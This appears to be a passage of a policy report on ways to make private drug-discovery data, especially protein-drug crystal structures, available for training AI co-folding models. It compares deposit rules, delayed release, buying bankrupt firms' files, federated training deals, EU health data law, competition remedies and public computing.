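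The rule works because scientists need journals to publish their papers. The scientist uploads the structure and the measurements behind it, the archive checks them and issues an identifier, and the journal asks for that identifier before it publishes the paper. Depositing the data takes the scientist a few hours, and public money pays for the archive and usually for the experiment. This policy has the strongest record in this area, because AlphaFold and its open rivals were all trained on the resulting archive.

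A company that doesn't want to publish a paper has no reason to comply. To get its structures, a government would have to tie the rule to something the company wants, such as approval to sell a drug. But US regulators approve only about 50 new drugs a year. Even ten structures for each would add just 500 a year, and companies often publish structures of their successful drugs anyway.

Discounts on synchrotron time might work better. Many companies collect their X-ray data at publicly funded synchrotrons, where academics usually pay nothing if they publish and companies pay to keep their results private. A synchrotron could offer a discount to companies that agree to deposit their structures several years later. Companies would probably still pay full price for their most sensitive projects.

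### Delayed release

A structure loses much of its commercial value when a drug project ends, but it is still useful for training a model. Under a delayed-release rule, a company would register each structure privately after solving it, then send it to the PDB after an agreed event, such as the end of the drug programme, the publication of a patent or the passing of a fixed number of years.

Requiring release after a fixed period is cruder than requiring it when a programme ends, and may seem less fair, but it is easier to enforce. The end of a programme is the easiest trigger to avoid, because a company can leave a programme formally open for years or argue that a new project on the same protein still needs the old structures.

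Finished drug programmes could supply a lot of data. Of 640 new drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008, more than half failed, and many others fail earlier. Apheris counts only about 3,000 structures added to the PDB since AlphaFold 3's training cut-off in September 2021 that contain an approved or investigational drug, or roughly 600 to 700 a year. If the five companies that fine-tuned OpenFold3 released 5% of their private structures each year, they would add about 1,000, though many would contain early molecules, which Apheris does not count.

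Companies have occasionally released this kind of data voluntarily. In 2010 GSK published more than 13,000 compounds that kill malaria parasites in the laboratory. Malaria drugs earn little, so GSK gave up little by helping its rivals. A company with a cancer programme would be more reluctant. Under a voluntary scheme, companies could also release mostly structures that resemble public ones, because those are the safest to give away. Somebody also has to clean up files that may be decades old, which is hard to justify to shareholders once the project has ended.

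### Buying the files of failed drugs

CTD Commons, an OpenAI Foundation grantee, is named after the Common Technical Document (CTD), the standard file that a company compiles for regulators as it develops a drug. The file covers animal toxicology, manufacturing methods, trial results and correspondence with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and can run to well over 10,000 pages.

Teslo, in *The Forgotten Files Project*, sets out how a fund could buy such files:

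1. The fund's lawyers watch for biotech companies that go bankrupt.
2. The fund bids for a non-exclusive right to the company's regulatory files.
3. A judge approves the sale under existing bankruptcy law.
4. The fund's staff digitise the files, remove patients' details and put everything in a searchable public database.

The fund pays the failed company's creditors. Anyone with a credible plan to revive the drug can outbid the fund, so the scheme shouldn't discourage companies from developing drugs.

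In one bankruptcy, two complete files sold for $25,000 each. Teslo estimates from this that 100 files, 20 for each of five kinds of drug, would cost about $2.5 million. That excludes the cost of lawyers and engineers. A single bankruptcy is also weak evidence of the price, and creditors may ask for more once they know a well-funded buyer wants every file.

The evidence that the files are worth having is stronger. Teslo cites an analysis of 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, which attributed 30–55% of large firms' advantage in approval times to their familiarity with the process. Large firms also have archives to train AI on. A manager at Novo Nordisk says that a model trained on the company's trial reports cut the time to draft a report from 12 weeks to 10 minutes.

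The files contain few binding poses, so they would do little to improve co-folding models. The toxicology results could improve models of drug properties, and the correspondence could help software that drafts applications. But a fund could also bid for a failed company's crystal structures, since a bankruptcy court can approve the sale of almost any data the company owns. If a company sold 200 structures for $25,000, each would cost $125, while OpenBind has spent up to £4,900 for each binding event so far.

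CTD Commons is at an early stage, and Mahajan and Trefethen describe its work as a test of whether it can get such files. Its leading organiser is Josh Morrison, president of 1Day Sooner, a non-profit that represents volunteers in medical research. If CTD Commons obtains files only from bankrupt companies, it will miss the archives of large firms, which rarely go bankrupt.

The FDA already has all these files but generally may not publish them, because US freedom-of-information law protects trade secrets. According to Teslo, this applies even to drugs that companies abandoned 20 years ago. The agency has been more open with its rejection letters, which it decided to publish as soon as it sent them. BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA’s Real-Time CRL Disclosures* reports that experts questioned whether informing investors this way was the FDA's job. According to FDA Law Blog's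 *CRL Release Update*, a formal petition then listed cases in which the agency had allegedly failed to remove confidential details, and asked it to warn companies before release. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Complete Response Letter Database* describes how the FDA has since paused publication, resumed it and proposed a formal rule. A rejection letter contains far less than a full file, so trying to publish full files without the owners' consent would probably meet much more resistance.

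### Exchanging data for models

Small companies can join Eli Lilly's TuneLab, which trades the use of models for data, through Revvity Signals, a company that sells software to laboratories. Revvity Signals' *TuneLab-at-Revvity Federated Learning Program* (2026) describes a repeating cycle:

1. A biotech company uses Lilly's models to choose which molecules to make.
2. It makes them and measures the properties that the models predict.
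3. It retrains the models on the results inside its own secure cloud account.
4. It sends the updated models to an outside firm that Lilly has chosen.
5. That firm sends back a combined model.

A company working on small molecules must contribute at least 1,000 measurements a year, such as five properties of 200 molecules. A company working on antibodies must contribute at least one property measured for 125 sequences. Old data counts, so a company that already has enough may not need to run new experiments at first.

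TuneLab lets small companies use models trained on data they could never afford, without having to build the software to run them. Lilly bears most of the cost. Participants also get a year of free software licences and some free credits for running models, but they have to buy more credits when those run out. Only existing Revvity Signals customers can join this way.

BioPharma Dive reported that about a dozen start-ups had joined at launch. If each contributed the minimum for small molecules, they would add 12,000 measurements a year and need more than 12 years to match what OpenADMET had measured by July 2026. They may contribute more than the minimum, and their molecules may be more varied. Without a published test of the models before and after the partners' data were added, it is hard to say how much the exchange has improved them.

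The exchange could also make small companies dependent on Lilly. Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch* warns that TuneLab could become a standard for judging early drug candidates, which would let Lilly quietly influence what other companies develop. Lilly doesn't see participants' molecules but asks for their experimental protocols. Participants can use the models and help adapt them, but they couldn't build a replacement without Lilly's original data.

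Companies may also find it difficult to leave such deals. *Proprietary Data and Specialist AI* (2026), a review of them by the law firm Goodwin, notes that data keeps influencing a model after the original files are removed. It also finds no established answer to who owns the improvements that partners' data brings. A small company should settle this in the contract, though it has little bargaining power when the other side is giving it the models for free.

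### Public conditions on federated training

The five companies that fine-tuned OpenFold3 owe the public nothing under their agreement. A public funder could help to pay for the next project of this kind and ask for something in return:

- The members could release the weights after a set time.
- They could let academics submit proteins and ligands to the model and receive predictions.
- They could run the model on public benchmarks and publish the scores.
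- They could admit small companies that have useful data but can't afford the usual terms.

Each of these policies would spread some of the benefit of private structures without sharing the structures themselves. The members would lose part of their exclusive advantage, and the funder would pay the remaining costs. Public funding alone doesn't achieve this. A European Union programme funded MELLODDY, as NetEase notes, but the partners published only some of their software and kept the shared model private.

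A funder would also need to offer something the companies value. Drug companies can easily pay for the computing, and they don't obviously need help with the work, since Apheris says the five companies went from their first joint training run to the finished model in under ten weeks. A funder might have more influence if it offered new data. For instance, the partnership behind LIGAND-AI could give early results to networks that agreed to open their models to academics. This would delay the public data slightly, but academics would gain access to a model trained on private data.

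Delayed release works much less well for model weights than for data. If open groups continue at their pace so far, weights released after five years would probably be obsolete, whereas a five-year-old crystal structure would still be useful. A condition requiring the release of weights would need a delay of perhaps a year, and companies would resist so short a delay more strongly.

They would also worry about leaks. Somebody may invent a better attack than the ones the five companies' model withstood, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Access through a website avoids most of this risk, because the members can limit the number of predictions and shut the service down. It lets academics use the model but not adapt it, which makes it a reasonable first condition for a funder to ask for. Publishing benchmark scores would be almost no burden on the members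 and would show everyone else how useful the private data is.

### Europe's rules on health data

The strongest legal duty to share data is in the European Health Data Space (EHDS), a European Union regulation that came into force in March 2025. Part of it gives patients access to their own records, and the rest covers secondary use, which is the reuse of health data for purposes such as research.

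Each EU country must set up a health data access body. A company or university applies to that body, stating its purpose and the data it needs. If the body issues a permit, the organisation that holds the data must hand it over, and the applicant works on it inside a secure computer system. Permits last up to ten years and can be extended for another ten, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EHDS Regulation*. The law firm expects a decision to take three to six months. The holder then has three months to deliver the data, or six in justified cases, so a start-up might wait between six months and a year.

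Training and testing AI count as research under the regulation. The text published by the Council of the EU lets access bodies charge fees that reflect the cost of providing data, and part of those fees can go to the holder for preparing it. Countries can set lower fees for university researchers and very small companies. A holder that fails in its duties can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a drug company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1 billion.

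None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* gives March 2027 as the deadline for the detailed rules and March 2029 as the start of secondary use for most kinds of data. These include health records, data on human pathogens and data from biobanks, according to the *Health Data Holders EHDS flyer* (2025) from SPMS, the Portuguese health ministry's digital agency. Secondary use of clinical trial data and human genetic data starts in March 2031, according to Sidley's *Navigating the European Health Data Space Regulation* (2025). Countries outside the EU can apply to join the system from 2035.

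The EHDS will barely affect the data that co-folding models need. Its 17 categories of data include neither structures of proteins with drugs bound to them nor chemical assays. Individual countries can add further kinds of health data, but a crystal structure from a drug project would be a strange addition because it contains no information about any patient's health. The regulation matters more for models that learn from patients' genes, proteins and medical histories. It could also affect pathogen research, since it requires holders of non-personal health data to provide it through open databases, which is in tension with proposals to restrict the most dangerous viral data.

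Trade secrets don't exempt a company from the regulation. The company must tell the access body which parts of a dataset are confidential and why, and the access body decides how to protect them. The access body must refuse access if it cannot deal with a serious risk to trade secrets. Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026), in *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations*, recommend that access bodies consider contracts, secure computer systems or derived datasets before refusing access. Their guidance isn't binding, and they acknowledge that access bodies need more practical advice on trade secrets.

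Much therefore depends on how 27 countries interpret "serious". DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, warns of fragmentation in *Safeguarding IP and trade secrets in the EHDS* (2025) and wants specialist teams in each access body. It also wants companies to be able to mark their dataset descriptions as confidential, because a public catalogue entry could itself reveal something to competitors. Companies will keep the most valuable trial data private if access bodies are too cautious, but may run fewer trials in Europe if those bodies are careless.

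Some companies already share trial data voluntarily. Lilly lists studies on Vivli, a platform where researchers can request patient-level data and analyse it in a secure system, according to Vivli's *Our Members*. Companies choose which studies to offer on Vivli, whereas an access body will make that decision under the EHDS.

### Biobanks and competition law

UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on half a million volunteers, shows how companies can fund shared data without keeping permanent exclusive access. Groups of drug companies paid to sequence the volunteers' DNA and measure proteins in their blood. In return, they had exclusive use of the results for less than a year before other approved researchers gained access. Researchers pay an access fee, work mainly on the biobank's own cloud platform and must return their results so that others can build on them. The companies accepted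 these terms because UK Biobank controlled the samples. A public body doesn't have that bargaining power over crystals that a company grew itself, though it would have some over companies that wanted to use a public laboratory.

Competition authorities can sometimes force a company to share what it already owns, but the legal test is demanding. In 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled on a case about IMS Health, which reported German drug sales using a copyrighted map of 1,860 areas that customers had come to rely on. The court held that refusing to license could be illegal if access was indispensable, the refusal blocked a new product and excluded all competition in a market, and the owner had no good justification. A demand for private protein structures would probably fail this test, because several drug companies have large collections and a rival can solve structures of its own, though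 slowly.

Merger review is more promising, because the companies need permission and the authority can set conditions. When Thomson bought Reuters in 2008, US and European authorities made them sell copies of several financial databases, so a competitor got the same data while the merged company kept its own copies. If two drug companies with large collections of structures merged, an authority could ask for a licensed copy. Conditions can also govern how a company uses data. In 2020 the European Commission made Google promise to keep Fitbit users' health data out of its advertising business for ten years.

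Before a competition authority could make merging drug companies sell a copy of their protein structures, it would have to show that combining the structures would harm competition. Authorities reviewing drug company mergers usually worry about overlapping drugs. The sale would also supply only one buyer. This would help limit concentration by creating another strong competitor, but universities would gain nothing unless the authority insisted on public release. Licensing deals such as those Isomorphic Labs is seeking would normally avoid merger review.

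### Finding the data and training on it

Some groups would share their data if others could find it, or would use it themselves if they had enough computing power. In April 2025 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created, proposed a Web of Biological Data. The Department of Energy would run it, mostly at public expense, as a single point of entry to datasets now scattered among agencies and laboratories. Common standards would make the datasets easier to combine.

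The catalogue would help researchers find which archive holds the measurements they need. It would do much less to open company data, because it gives drug companies no new reason to share. Foreign researchers might not benefit much either, because the commission was worried about China's progress in biotechnology and wanted tighter protection for American data.

Public computing programmes help groups that have data but lack the computing power to train on it, such as a university laboratory with hundreds of unpublished structures. A group applies for time on a public machine and, if reviewers approve the project, trains its model there for free or at low cost. The US began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024. In 2025, the UK opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 AI chips. The EU's AI Factories offer computing to start-ups and small companies.

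Machines of this size could easily train a co-folding model. If Isambard-AI's chips are about as fast as the ones OpenFold used, the whole machine could repeat OpenFold3's final run in 16 hours and OpenDDE's much larger one in just over three days. But applicants have to compete for time with researchers in other fields. They also need people who can train these models, which is difficult, and a company may not be allowed to put a partner's confidential data on a shared computer.

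A government could also trade free computing for data, giving a biotech company time on a public machine if the company agreed to deposit its training structures five years later. Lilly has already shown that small companies will contribute data in return for technology they can't afford, and a public version of this exchange would eventually make the data open.

### The options compared

| Policy | Barrier it lowers | Who bears the cost | Evidence so far | Likeliest way to fail |
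|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit rules | Secrecy after publication | Public funders, and authors' time | Very strong for academic structures | Companies don't publish |
| Delayed release | Secrecy after a project ends | Companies | A few voluntary releases | Companies keep old projects formally open |
| Buying failed firms' files | Lost data | Charities or taxpayers | Two files sold for $25,000 each | Prices rise, and large firms' files stay private |
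| TuneLab | Lack of models | Lilly, and partners through their data | About a dozen start-ups at launch | Partners come to depend on Lilly |
| Public conditions on federated training | Members-only models | Members and a public funder | Strong for the method, none for the conditions | Companies decline the money |
| European Health Data Space | Refusal to share patient data | Holders and applicants | None before 2029 | Access bodies read the trade-secret rule too broadly |
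| Merger conditions | One owner of combined data | Merging companies | Good in financial data | No suitable merger |
| Web of Biological Data | Scattered data | Taxpayers | Proposal only | Companies don't join |
| Public computing | Lack of computers | Taxpayers | Large machines already running | Too few skilled staff |

Of these policies, buying failed companies' data and offering public resources in exchange for data deposits look most useful for co-folding models. Both can yield actual structures, neither needs a new legal power over private property, and a funder could try either on a small scale within about a year.

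### Whether forced sharing would reduce investment

The main objection to compulsory sharing is that companies will collect less data if they expect to have to share it. This applies even to a law that covers only data already collected, because a company that has seen one such law will reasonably expect another.

The objection is weaker against a policy that only delays publication. In the earlier example, a company makes $5 million on its measurements if it keeps them secret and loses $4 million if it publishes them, so secrecy is worth $9 million. Ten other firms would gain $40 million from immediate release. Suppose the remaining value of secrecy falls by 30% each year as the project moves on, while the other firms' gain falls by only 10% for each year of delay, because old structures can still be used to train new models.

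| Release | Company's loss from sharing | Company's profit | Other firms' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $9.0 million | –$4.0 million | $40.0 million |
| After 2 years | $4.4 million | $0.6 million | $32.4 million |
| After 5 years | $1.5 million | $3.5 million | $23.6 million |
| After 10 years | $0.3 million | $4.7 million | $13.9 million |

With a two-year delay before release, the company would barely make a profit, and since drug research is risky, it might still not go ahead. With a five-year delay, it would earn 70% of the $5 million it could have made by keeping the data secret, and the others would still get more than half of the possible benefit. A funder could pay the company the remaining $1.5 million so that it loses nothing by releasing the data.

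The result depends heavily on how fast secrecy loses its value. If the value of secrecy also fell by only 10% a year, releasing the structures after five years would cost the company $5.3 million and turn its profit into a small loss. Drug projects often last more than ten years, so secrecy could well lose value this slowly for structures from a company's most important programmes. A single compulsory deadline would be too short for some structures and needlessly long for others.

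In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so a government that discloses them after promising confidentiality may have to compensate the owner. The case concerned pesticide data. Under current US law, a company can get ten years of exclusive use of such data, after which rivals may rely on it to get their own products approved. They have to pay for this until 15 years after the company submitted the data, and an arbitrator sets the price if the two sides can't agree. The rivals don't necessarily see the data, so the scheme wouldn't necessarily help anyone train a model, but it shows that a government can require a company to share the benefit of its data and still have rivals pay toward its investment.

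Yoshua Bengio favoured a similar mixture for drug data, telling Science|Business in 2021 that companies should be encouraged to share "by force of contract and financial rewards for doing the right things". For protein structures, the best place to start seems to be paying companies that volunteer to release them after a delay of about five years, because companies can then hold back the few projects where secrecy matters most. The price they would charge is unknown. At £1,000 per structure, a collection as large as that of the five companies would cost about £20 million, roughly a fifth of the cost of producing as many structures at OpenBind's rate so far.

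A flat price would attract the structures that companies value least, many of them near-duplicates of public ones. The funder could avoid this by paying more for structures that differ from anything in the PDB. A company could run the similarity search from Runs N' Poses on its own computers and disclose only the scores until it had agreed on a price. The funder could check the scores when the structures arrived and pay the balance only if the scores were right.
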